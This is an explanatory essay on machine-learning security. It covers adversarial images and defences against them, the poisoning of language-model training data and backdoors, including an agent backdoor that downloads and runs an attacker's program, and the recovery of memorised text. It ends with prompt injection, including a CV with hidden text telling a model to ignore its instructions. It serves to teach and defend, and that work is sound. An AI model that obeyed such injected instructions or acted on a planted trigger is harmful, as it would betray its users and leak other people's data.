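Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered a simpler explanation, which starts from a linear classifier. This classifier multiplies each pixel value xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds up the results:

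score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose that a positive score means "pedestrian" and that an attacker may change each pixel by at most ε. To raise the score as far as possible, he brightens every pixel with a positive weight and darkens every pixel with a negative one. All the changes then push the score the same way and none cancel. If m is the average size of a weight, ignoring its sign, the total is

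change in score = ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε × m × n

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.01 is 1% of a pixel's range. With 10,000 pixels and an average weight of 0.1, changing every pixel by that amount moves the score by 0.01 × 0.1 × 10,000 = 10. If ordinary photographs score between −5 and 5, the attacker can reverse any answer.

Random changes of the same size barely affect the score. About half raise it and half lower it, so they mostly cancel, and the typical total change is only about 0.01 × 0.1 × √10,000 = 0.1. This is why a network can correctly classify a grainy photograph but misclassify an adversarial one that looks clean.

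Designers build neural networks largely from linear pieces because these are easier to train, though the networks as a whole are not linear. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore calculated how a network's loss responds to each pixel and moved every pixel one small step in the direction that increased the loss. This made one network misread 89.4% of a set of handwritten digits, though the changes were visible in this case. The same method raised the error rate of a linear classifier for 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99%.

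The attack works, but the explanation for it has a gap. Tanay and Griffin point out that the score of the unaltered picture is also a sum over all the pixels. Enlarging a picture lets the attacker move the score further, but the score he has to overcome grows in proportion. In the example above, a change of 10 is large only because ordinary scores stay within 5. When Tanay and Griffin enlarged handwritten digits from 28 to 200 pixels on each side (over 50 times as many pixels), the change needed to fool the classifier looked just as strong as before.

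In one experiment, a linear classifier learned to classify pictures whose left half was noise and whose right half was either black or white. It learned to ignore the left half, so the only way to change its answer was to turn the right half from black towards white, which anyone would notice. A linear classifier that adds up 10,000 pixels therefore need not have adversarial images.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested whether networks behave linearly around a given picture. The networks divide possible images into regions and are exactly linear only within each region. The path from a picture to its adversarial version crossed many regions, typically more than a path in a random direction. So the linear explanation accounts well for how tiny changes add up, but it does not predict which classifiers are vulnerable.

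Tanay and Griffin propose instead that the boundary between two classes passes very close to the pictures. The boundary can tilt in directions in which the training pictures hardly vary, and this does not reduce accuracy on those pictures. In their experiments with linear classifiers, stronger regularisation, which penalises complicated solutions, reduced the problem.

### Patterns that people do not use

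Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, look for the cause of adversarial examples in the data. Training favours any pattern that helps predict the label, whether or not people can see it. For example, photographs of cats might share a faint texture that photographs of dogs lack. A network that uses the texture will be more accurate, but an attacker can add it to a picture of a dog without anyone noticing. Ilyas and colleagues call such patterns non-robust features, because the patterns predict the label well but a small change can reverse them.

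They tested this with a relabelling experiment:

1. They altered each training picture slightly, so that an ordinary network put it in a different class. The network might now classify a dog as a cat, though people still saw a dog.
2. They changed the label to match the network's wrong answer.
3. They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary, unaltered ones with their correct labels.

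The new training set looks full of mistakes to a person, but the new network classified ordinary pictures far better than chance. It must have learned from the faint patterns that the attack had added, and those patterns must also occur in real pictures of cats. In one version, the new labels were random, so the visible object was no guide to the label. In a harder version, each class always received the same wrong label, so a network that learned only from the visible objects would have mislabelled ordinary pictures. The network still learned enough from the faint patterns to classify them.

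The theory also explains transfer. Two networks trained on similar photographs will probably learn many of the same faint patterns, so a picture that exploits those patterns will fool both.

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) reproduces the relabelling experiment but argues that non-robust features are not the only cause. Some adversarial images seem to exploit blind spots in one particular set of parameters rather than patterns from the data. The relabelling experiment is still the most direct evidence for any of these explanations. It also suggests that many adversarial errors come from patterns that training favours because they lower the average loss, a measure that gives no reason to prefer a cat's ears to its faint texture.

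### Training on attacked images

If ordinary training favours fragile patterns, one remedy is to change what the network trains on. In adversarial training, an attack program alters each training picture, and the network learns to give the altered picture its correct label. As a formula, training looks for parameters θ that make this quantity small:

average over examples (x, y) of [ the maximum, over allowed changes δ, of ℓ(h(x + δ), y) ]

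Here h is the network with parameters θ and ℓ is the loss. Inside the brackets, the attack program searches for the change that increases the loss most. The training procedure then adjusts θ to reduce that maximum loss. Researchers call this a min-max problem because it minimises a maximum.

Nobody can calculate the maximum exactly for a large network, so the attack program usually approximates it in about ten small steps. According to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, this makes each training step take nine times as much computation.

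Goodfellow and colleagues tried an early version of adversarial training, using images altered by a one-step attack. The error on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on images with random noise instead left the error between 86% and 91%, which is consistent with random changes tending to cancel out.

The standard test of such defences uses CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes, such as cat, ship and truck. The attacker may change each colour value by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255, or about 3%. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests each network with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, and reports how often the network still gives the right answer. Even the best network fails on about a quarter of the photographs.

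| Network | Accuracy on ordinary photographs | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, published in 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best result as of April 2026, published in 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Accuracy measured under attack is an upper limit, since a better attack may find more errors. One network on the leaderboard scored 75.28% against AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but a stronger attack lowered its score to 73.10%. Three published defences on the leaderboard score below 1%.

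CIFAR-10 is also an easy test. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the best network on RobustBench gets 75.22% of ordinary photographs right and 42.66% of attacked ones.

Adversarial training mainly protects against the kind of change the network trained on. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues trained networks on photographs overlaid with geometric patterns. The networks became better at handling patterns with new shapes but not patterns with new colours.

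### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that in a simple artificial setting no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose a classifier has one strong clue, which indicates the right class 90% of the time and which the attacker cannot reverse. It also has 100 weak clues. Each weak clue is a number that averages +0.3 in one class and −0.3 in the other, with a random spread (standard deviation) of 1.

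A single weak clue is nearly useless, but the average of all 100 has a spread of only 0.1, so its sign indicates the right class about 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can shift each weak clue by 0.6 can move the average from +0.3 to −0.3, and a classifier that relies on the average is then wrong about 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong clue is right 90% of the time, with or without the attack. The designer therefore has to choose between higher accuracy when there is no attack and resistance to the attack.

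*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) argues that this attack does not always produce a genuine adversarial input. Sometimes the strong clue already indicates the wrong class. Once the attacker has shifted the weak clues as well, all the evidence favours that class, and it is the most reasonable answer.

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that accuracy and robustness need not conflict on the usual image benchmarks. In these collections, pictures from different classes differ by more than the attacker is allowed to change them. A classifier could therefore, in principle, get every test picture right and keep the same answer under every allowed change. The paper attributes the trade-off to flaws in current training methods.

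In practice, the loss of accuracy is large. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 184 adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design. Under the attack limits described above, the adversarially trained networks were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs and 17.5 points less accurate on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, with a limit half as large, the difference was 8.5 points. Restricting the comparison to identical designs reduces the CIFAR-100 difference to 14.0 points but leaves the others about the same.

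Adversarial training does not always reduce accuracy on ordinary images. In 2014 experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues, it lowered the error rate on ordinary digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. So nobody has shown that the loss of accuracy is unavoidable, but a company that adopts today's methods should expect more mistakes on ordinary photographs, even if attacks are rare.

### How far more data and larger networks go

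A network might also be fragile because it is too small or has trained on too few pictures. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this by training hundreds of networks adversarially on CIFAR-10 and on artificial pictures in the same style. They fitted formulas that predict the loss from the size of the network and the amount of training data. With artificial pictures of perfect quality, one of these becomes

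loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants. Increasing N and D shrinks the first two terms but not E. The formulas helped them train the network that now leads RobustBench, which beat the previous best by almost three points. They also predict that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%, however large the network. Even reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time.

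To find out why accuracy would level off, three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked photographs that the best network got wrong. On average, the three people got only about 64% of these right. If people also recognised every photograph the network got right, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted limit.

The team judged 727 of the attacked photographs invalid because they no longer matched their labels, either showing no recognisable object or seeming to show a different one. Leaving these out raises the network's score to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%. The gap is still about 17 points, so the invalid photographs explain the limit on accuracy better than they explain why the network does worse than people. However, the human estimate comes from only three members of the research team, a very small sample.

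Zimmerli and colleagues studied attacks on 36 existing networks, which had been trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion pictures. The attacks made visible changes to images, such as overlaying patterns or altering colours. Their success rate was 3.2 percentage points lower for each tenfold increase in training data, and 13.4 points lower for each tenfold increase in network size. The fitted line for data falls only from about 36% at 1.2 million pictures to 23% at 22 billion. Even this may overstate the effect of data, because the networks trained on more data also tended to be larger.

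Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, suggest a geometric reason why fragility persists. They started from random noise and altered it until a network assigned it to a class, such as cat, with over 90% confidence. They repeated this many times and measured how many independent directions the resulting images varied in. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, so there are 3,072 possible directions. Real photographs of one class varied substantially in about 10 of them, but the images that an ordinary network accepted, most of which looked like noise to a person, varied in about 3,060.

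If the images a network classifies as "cat" fill almost the whole space of possible images, every photograph of a dog is close to one of them. Ordinary training does little to prevent this, because the training loss is measured only on the collected photographs. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones accepted images that varied in fewer directions, but even for the most robust network the number of directions was about 250. This is only a correlation, as Salvatore and colleagues show a causal link only in a simplified geometric model.

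Human vision is the main reason to think much more robust classifiers are possible. People easily recognise the altered pictures that reduce an ordinary network's accuracy to 0%, and the six people whom Zimmerli and colleagues tested stayed above 93% accuracy on their patterned photographs. The comparison is not quite fair, because an attack program can calculate how a network responds to each pixel but cannot do this for a brain. Nobody knows how people would do against pictures optimised to fool them in the same way.

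Researchers have recently tried giving models more time to reason about a picture. In *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) describe an earlier test in which extra reasoning reduced the success rate of image attacks on an OpenAI model only from 46% to 39%. In their own experiments on models that answer questions about pictures, extra computation and explicit instructions to ignore misleading text helped models that had already gone through extensive adversarial training, but did little for models without it. Extra reasoning therefore cannot yet replace adversarial training.

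### Proofs for individual photographs

Attack programs can show only that a network is fragile, not that it is safe. Certified robustness is a proof that no allowed change to a particular photograph will alter the network's answer.

The proof is easy for a linear classifier. In the earlier example, an attacker could move the score by at most 10, so any photograph with a score above 10 is safe. For a deep network, a program can calculate, layer by layer, the lowest and highest value each internal number could take. If the lowest possible score for the chosen class is above the highest possible score for every other class, the attacker cannot change the answer. But the calculation often combines extremes that could never occur together, so the ranges grow with each layer and soon become too wide to prove anything. Networks trained to keep the ranges narrow lose a lot of accuracy.

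One such network on RobustBench, from 2020, is proven robust to small changes on 32.24% of the test photographs. AutoAttack failed to fool it on 32.64%, so the proof covers nearly all the photographs for which a proof was possible. But the network classifies only 44.73% of unaltered photographs correctly. Another method, randomised smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of a photograph and takes the most common answer. A large enough majority implies, with high statistical confidence, that small changes to the photograph cannot alter the result.

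These proofs give worst-case guarantees, even though nobody can specify what a cat looks like. They rely on a much narrower rule, that tiny changes to a photograph should not alter the right answer. The rule covers only changes within a stated limit, which excludes stickers, rotations and shadows. It is also sometimes wrong, as the 727 invalid pictures in Bartoldson's study show.

### Stickers on road signs

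An attacker who wants a car to miss a stop sign could cover the sign, and Gilmer and colleagues found no convincing case of a real attacker limited to invisible changes. They ask anyone who studies a set of rules for attackers in the name of security to give at least one realistic example, and they consider even a rough analysis of the actual system the bare minimum. The CIFAR-10 test is hard to defend by this standard, though it is still useful for studying how networks fail.

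Road-sign attacks are closer to a realistic threat, since the attacker visibly changes a physical object. In 2018 researchers published RP2, which uses stickers on a real sign to hide it from a recognition system. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reported that RP2 worked 63.5% of the time against the academic model it was designed for, but only 18.9% when transferred to other academic models. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first success against a commercial car, using altered speed-limit signs.

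Wang and colleagues ran a much larger test, published at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They reproduced RP2 and two later attacks, prepared each with two publicly available models, and tried them on four popular cars from 2023 and 2024, using stop signs and speed-limit signs. Only one car could recognise both kinds of sign, so there were 30 combinations of attack, model, car and sign. They drove past each sign three times at 5 miles per hour and counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign when it should have.

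The attack never worked in 28 of the 30 combinations. It worked every time in the other two, both of which involved the stop sign on the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, whereas the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer between models. One attack that had worked 89.8% of the time in its original paper did not work on any of the four cars.

Wang and colleagues suggest that part of the difference comes from how the cars store what they detect. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the camera could detect the sign. If an attack has a 90% chance of working at each of ten independent moments, it has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of hiding the sign throughout. When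 Wang and colleagues used a measure that takes memory into account, the success rates of some attacks fell from a reported 50% to 90% to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the model.

Memory cannot be the whole explanation, because the attacks also failed on the one car without it, and both successes were against a car that had it. Differences between the commercial systems and the public models probably matter too. If so, an attacker who obtained a car's software might do better. The slow speed may also have helped the cars by giving their cameras more time to detect each sign.

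The memory is an example of how software around a learned model can make an attack harder without making the model more robust. But it helps attacks that make a car detect a sign that is not there. An attack that works only 10% of the time at each of ten independent moments has about a 65% chance of working at least once, and the car may then remember the false sign until it has driven past.

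## Training language models on text that anyone can publish

Developers train large language models, the learned systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on text collected mainly from the public web, where anyone can publish. Nobody has read most of this training text, whereas people had labelled every training photograph in the ImageNet contest.

### Why grammars and scripts fell short

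Programmers first tried to write conversational software by hand. ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the mid-1960s, compared each typed sentence with a list of patterns and filled in a matching template. It could answer "I am unhappy" with "Do you think coming here will help you not to be unhappy?" The script listed "unhappy" with a few similar words only to select a template, and contained no information about what unhappiness is or what causes it. Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, from around 1970, had a proper grammar and could identify what a sentence referred to, but only for a simulated table of coloured blocks.

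A program needs more than grammar to interpret language. In "The piano did not fit through the door because it was too wide", "it" refers to the piano. If the last word is "narrow", "it" refers to the door. The two sentences have the same grammar, so a program needs facts about pianos and doors to interpret them. Engineers would have had to write down such facts for every subject people talk about. Open-ended conversation also has no specification. Many different letters could politely ask a landlord to fix the damp, and nobody can state a rule that separates them from all the bad ones.

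### Predicting the next token

Language models learn from text without labels, because each text supplies its own answers. A program splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the parameters to make the token that actually came next more probable. For a text of T tokens, training tries to reduce

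average loss = −(1/T) × [ ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T ]

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token after processing all the earlier ones. A token that the model considered 50% likely adds 0.69 to the sum, and one it considered 1% likely adds 4.6. Raising e to the power of the average loss gives the perplexity. A perplexity of 100 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely tokens.

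This stage is called pretraining. In post-training, developers use a much smaller set of example conversations, ratings and practice tasks to turn the model into an assistant.

Good predictions depend on grammar, facts and style, and many facts appear only rarely, so pretraining needs a great deal of text. A common rule of thumb is to train on 20 tokens per parameter. A model with 13 billion parameters, small by current standards, would need 260 billion tokens. Someone reading 250 words a minute without stopping would take about 1,500 years to read them.

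Karpathy compares a dataset to source code. A software project records who wrote each line, and usually someone else has reviewed it, but the sentences that shape a language model's answers about a medicine or a computer command come mostly from strangers. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) report in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that about 97% of the available documents in Dolma 3, an openly published training collection, come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and only 0.067% from Wikipedia. Developers write the filters and choose the post-training data, so they control part of the "source code", but they have not read most of it.

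### How many documents a backdoor takes

Researchers used to measure data poisoning as a share of the training data. An attacker who needed 0.1% of the text would have to supply 260 million tokens to poison the 13-billion-parameter model, and more for a larger one. Large models therefore seemed hard to poison.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs stays nearly constant as the training set grows. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, planted a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, the trigger phrase, and 400 to 900 random tokens.

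Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The attack was meant to make a model produce garbled text when its prompt contained a trigger. It failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250. The trigger raised the perplexity of the models' output by more than 200, and a rise of 50 already indicates noticeably garbled text. Without the trigger, the output stayed normal.

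For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens. That model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra clean text did not make the poison less effective, possibly because larger models need fewer examples to learn something.

In smaller experiments, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data. In one, a trigger made a partly trained model switch from English to German. In another, Souly and colleagues poisoned the fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset) of Llama 3.1 8B so that the model complied with harmful requests containing a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

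These results have important limits. Making a model produce gibberish is more of a nuisance than a useful attack, and harder behaviours might need more documents. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the pretraining backdoors would survive realistic post-training, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. The largest model they tested had 13 billion parameters, and the leading models are much larger.

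A developer is unlikely to notice such an attack from a drop in quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found that perplexity on clean text rises roughly as a power of the poisoned share. They tested much larger shares, but if the pattern holds for smaller ones, 250 poisoned documents would have almost no effect on overall quality.

### Getting text into a training set

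The attacker still has to get those documents into the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed two cheap ways to do this.

The first attack works on image collections distributed as lists of web addresses and captions. Each user downloads the images separately. Some of the domains in these lists have expired, so an attacker can buy them and put up different pictures. For $60, Carlini and colleagues could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. For $1,000, they could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of each of ten datasets.

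The other attack targets Wikipedia. Its editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but its official snapshots copy articles in a predictable order. An attacker can work out to the minute when the snapshot will reach an article and change the article just before. The snapshot keeps the change even after an editor undoes it.

Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset at the time. They recommended publishing a cryptographic hash for every item, a short code computed from the file's exact contents, so that a replaced picture would no longer match its hash. Six of the ten datasets adopted this, though hash checks also reject pictures with harmless changes such as resizing. For Wikipedia, the team suggested visiting articles in random order or waiting for moderators' corrections before adding new text.

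Since then, the work of Souly and colleagues has greatly lowered the estimate of how much poison a simple attack needs, and Graf and colleagues have examined a broader way in: comments on other people's websites. They estimated the chance that a comment attempted on a random page would reach a training set:

- 3.4% of crawled pages have a comment section.
- 71.9% of inserted comments survive the conversion of the page to plain text.
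- 5.5% of the resulting documents pass the filters for length, language and quality.

Multiplying these gives about 0.13%, so getting 250 documents through would take roughly 190,000 attempts. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million, and automated commenting software can post that many. The filters judge a page as a whole, so a poisoned comment is more likely to pass if it sits under a good article. Text in automated advertisements does not reach the training data, because it appears only when a browser runs the page's code, and Common Crawl saves pages without running it.

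Graf and colleagues simulated the comments instead of posting them. Many sites run spam filters that do not show in a page's code, so the true success rate may be lower. The researchers also tested only one developer's filters.

### Whether the backdoor survives post-training

Evidence conflicts on whether post-training removes biases learned from planted text. Graf and colleagues trained models on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. When this text made up 0.1% of the training tokens, a 1.3-billion-parameter model chose the favoured company 19 percentage points more often than a model trained without it. After post-training, the difference fell to 2.6 points. Larger models generally kept less of the bias than smaller ones.

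In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found the opposite trend with a more dangerous behaviour. They trained models to work as agents that type commands on a user's computer. Their backdoor made an agent download a program from the attacker's server and run it. The attacker could replace that program at any time without changing the model again.

The most effective trigger was a folder path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear naturally on a targeted company's computers. Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text and post-trained only on clean data. They gave each agent 32 attempts at every prompt and counted the attack as successful if any attempt produced the malicious command. The success rate was 13.1% for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% with 1.7 billion and 92.7% with 4 billion. On ordinary command-line tasks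 without the trigger, the agents never produced the command, and their scores on capability tests matched those of clean models.

The form of the poison also mattered. Poisoning with example conversations that showed the malicious behaviour worked on only 3.2% of prompts in the largest model. The 92.7% came from documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a note about a routine software update. These documents are also harder to filter, because they contain no suspicious conversation.

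The two studies' results may differ because one planted a general preference and the other planted a response to a trigger. Clean post-training includes many ordinary questions, which may weaken a general preference. It probably contains few examples of the trigger, so it does little to change the model's response to the trigger.

The 250 documents and the 92.7% should not be combined, because 0.1% of the text in the study by Hu and colleagues was about 500,000 documents. Their only test with 2,500 documents was a single run with a weaker trigger, a rare string of characters that an attacker would have to place where the agent reads it, as in prompt injection. The attack worked on 1.4% of prompts in that run.

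### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

The company that trains a model can also be the attacker. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays a dishonest company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it reverse the classifier's decision on any application by changing a few minor digits. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the classifier from an honestly trained one.

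They prove two main results. The first applies to any classifier and assumes that the inspector can only submit inputs and look at the outputs. It uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce:

1. The company adds a signature checker to an honest classifier.
2. The checker treats the minor digits of each application as a possible signature of the rest.
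3. If the signature is valid, the checker overrides the classifier's decision. Otherwise it does nothing.

The bank cannot find any application on which the altered classifier differs from the original, because doing so would require forging a signature. The proof assumes only that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, as does almost all of modern cryptography. Someone who inspects the model's internals might still notice the signature checker.

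The other result holds even if the inspector has every parameter and all the training data, but it covers only certain simple networks. One type computes

answer = sign of [ w₁ cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + … + wₘ cos(2π(gₘ·x + bₘ)) ]

Here x is the input, training sets the weights w, and the vectors g are supposed to be random. The dishonest company picks a secret vector k and chooses each g so that g·k is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to an input then shifts every cosine by about half a turn, which reverses its sign and so reverses the sum and the answer. The company follows the training procedure exactly and tampers only with the random numbers.

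Telling these vectors from truly random ones would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on some lattice-based encryption. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, who co-wrote the 2022 theorem, told NPR in *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) that the attack matters only if there are quantum computers "larger than the Earth or more". The attack also concerns lattices with extra structure, whereas the theorem relies on general ones. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026), Anthropic says that three companion papers increase confidence in unstructured lattices.

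The theorem rules out a general test that would let a customer accept models from anyone. It also limits certificates of robustness. Even if a training method produced classifiers with no adversarial inputs, a backdoored copy could look the same to the inspector yet have an adversarial input close to every ordinary input.

Several defences remain possible. The customer can require proof that the company ran the agreed training procedure, and can supply or verify the random numbers it used. This takes much more computation than ordinary training and does not help a customer who also relies on the company to design the procedure. Adding random noise to inputs can disable a backdoor if the attacker's changes are smaller than the noise. A little extra training is less reliable, because Goldwasser and colleagues show how to build networks that such training does not change.

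The 2022 proof for inspectors who can see the parameters does not cover deep networks such as language models. According to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), a later method extends to language models but needs a cryptographic tool that is still impractical. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) cover deep networks whose first layer stays random. They also report that, in the cosine construction, an attacker without the key can efficiently find adversarial inputs stronger than those the key provides.

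An outsider who can only poison data has less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of training examples. If training can learn the trigger rule from a set of examples, a defender with equally many labelled examples can recover the rule by running the same training. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker cannot install it by poisoning labels. But the defender needs examples that contain the trigger, which are hard to get before an attack. The result does not provide a way to find out whether a model has a backdoor.

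### Recovering the training text

Language models can also reproduce their training text, which may be private or copyrighted. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier findings that this memorisation increases with model size and with how often a passage appears in the training data.

*Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports tests on four commercial models and fourteen books that recovered near-verbatim text. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 produced it without a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards). Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced the most text, but this does not show that it had memorised more than the others. Extraction gives only a lower limit on what a model has memorised, because a different prompt might recover more.

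Safeguards against copying can hide memorised text without removing it. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that three commercial models, after being fine-tuned on one author's work, reproduced passages from books by unrelated authors. About 90% of the extracted passages longer than 150 words did not appear in two large web collections, but 80 of the 81 test books are in Books3 or LibGen, two collections of largely pirated books. This is strong circumstantial evidence that the developers had trained the models on complete copies.

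Removing duplicates reduces memorisation and requires little beyond the computing needed to search the collection. Katherine Lee and colleagues found in 2021 that it cut verbatim copying about tenfold and shortened training slightly. It does not protect a secret that appears only once, and it does little against poisoned text that varies. In tests by Graf and colleagues, a filter for duplicate documents did not stop the comments.

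Differential privacy gives an actual guarantee. Take two training sets, D and D′, that differ in one example. A training procedure A is differentially private if, for every set S of possible resulting models,

Pr[A(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) is in S] + δ

with ε and δ small. (Here ε measures privacy loss, not a change to pixels.) The guarantee means that adding or removing one example barely changes which model is likely to result, so the model can reveal little about that example. To achieve this, the training program limits how much each example can change the parameters at each step and adds random noise.

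The noise makes the model worse, and reducing its effect takes more data and computing. Google's VaultGemma, a model with one billion parameters released in 2025, has an ε of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google found it about as capable as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. The guarantee is weaker for a book, because a book fills many sequences.

Limiting the influence of each example protects less against poisoning as the attacker adds examples, and the guarantee weakens quickly. With an ε of 2, one example can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e², or about 7. For 250 examples the limit is e⁵⁰⁰, which is too large to give any protection in practice.

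### Compromised packages and poisoned models

Most conventional software also depends on packages written by strangers. In March 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that remote logins on a test machine were taking half a second too long. He traced the delay to XZ Utils, a compression tool used on most Linux systems. Someone who had spent about two years earning the maintainer's trust had put a backdoor into two releases, hiding part of it in files that looked like test data.

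Freund found it partly by luck, so packages are not easy to check either. But once he had, others could compare the releases with the public source code, review every change from the same account, and tell users to return to an earlier version.

None of these steps works as well on a model. If a developer trains one model with 250 poisoned documents and another without them, nearly all the parameters will differ slightly, and no identifiable group of parameters will contain the backdoor. A developer who finds the documents can delete them from the dataset, but the model keeps what it learned from them. Retraining from scratch removes their effect but can cost many millions of dollars. Further training on clean text is cheaper, but a developer who does not know the trigger cannot check whether it removed the backdoor.

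Some supply-chain defences also work for training data. Developers can use hashes and signatures, keep dated copies, record where each document came from and restrict who can edit the post-training examples. These measures show that a file has not changed since someone recorded it, but not that it was harmless then, so a comment that was already poisoned would still pass a hash check.

There is too much training text to review every change, and automatic filters are a weak substitute. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested several filters on 100 poisoned examples mixed with 5,040 clean ones. Most configurations found none of the poisoned examples, and the best missed more than half. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) argues that poisoning can survive such filtering, and its tests include defenders who know exactly how the attack works.

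Careful software projects also use reproducible builds, in which outsiders compile the public source code and check that they get exactly the same program. Repeating a large training run to check a model in the same way would cost about as much as the original and require the same data, software and random numbers, which few developers publish.

Limiting what a program may do is the conventional security measure that carries over best to language models. An agent with the backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted still has to issue a command, and conventional code can block that command or ask the user to approve it, whatever the trigger was. This does not help when the harm is in the text itself, such as a biased recommendation or a subtle flaw in a program the model writes.

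## Assistants that read untrusted text and act on it

An AI agent is a language model that can operate software tools. The user types a sentence or two, and the model works out the steps. An article in Mint describes someone who asks an agent to summarise a thousand-page document, check it against private files on a laptop and email the result to a team. A programmer could automate this, but writing the program would take longer than doing the job by hand, and the program would be useless for the next request.

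Older automation suits tasks that repeat in the same form. A mail rule can file every message from a bank, but it cannot find the suppliers who want to move a delivery and suggest dates that fit the user's calendar. Much office work consists of small tasks like this, each slightly different. People don't usually write a specification for a task they will do once, so the user's request is the only specification, and it leaves a lot unstated.

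To do such tasks, an agent has to read emails, shared documents and web pages that other people wrote. Any of them can contain a prompt injection, which is text that the model follows as an instruction even though it did not come from the user. The programmer Simon Willison named the attack in 2022. Unlike poisoned training text, a prompt injection works as soon as an agent reads it, without changing the model's parameters.

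### A CV with a hidden instruction

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a system that screens job applicants. The developer instructs a language model to assess whether a CV meets the requirements, and the system adds each CV below that instruction. One candidate includes hidden text that tells the model to ignore its instructions and approve the CV for interview. If the model complies, the candidate has controlled the screening decision without being able to log in to the system.

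The harm here is small, since an interviewer will probably notice that the candidate is unsuitable, but it grows with what the system can do. If the same model can search the applicant database and send email, a CV could contain instructions to send out other applicants' details.

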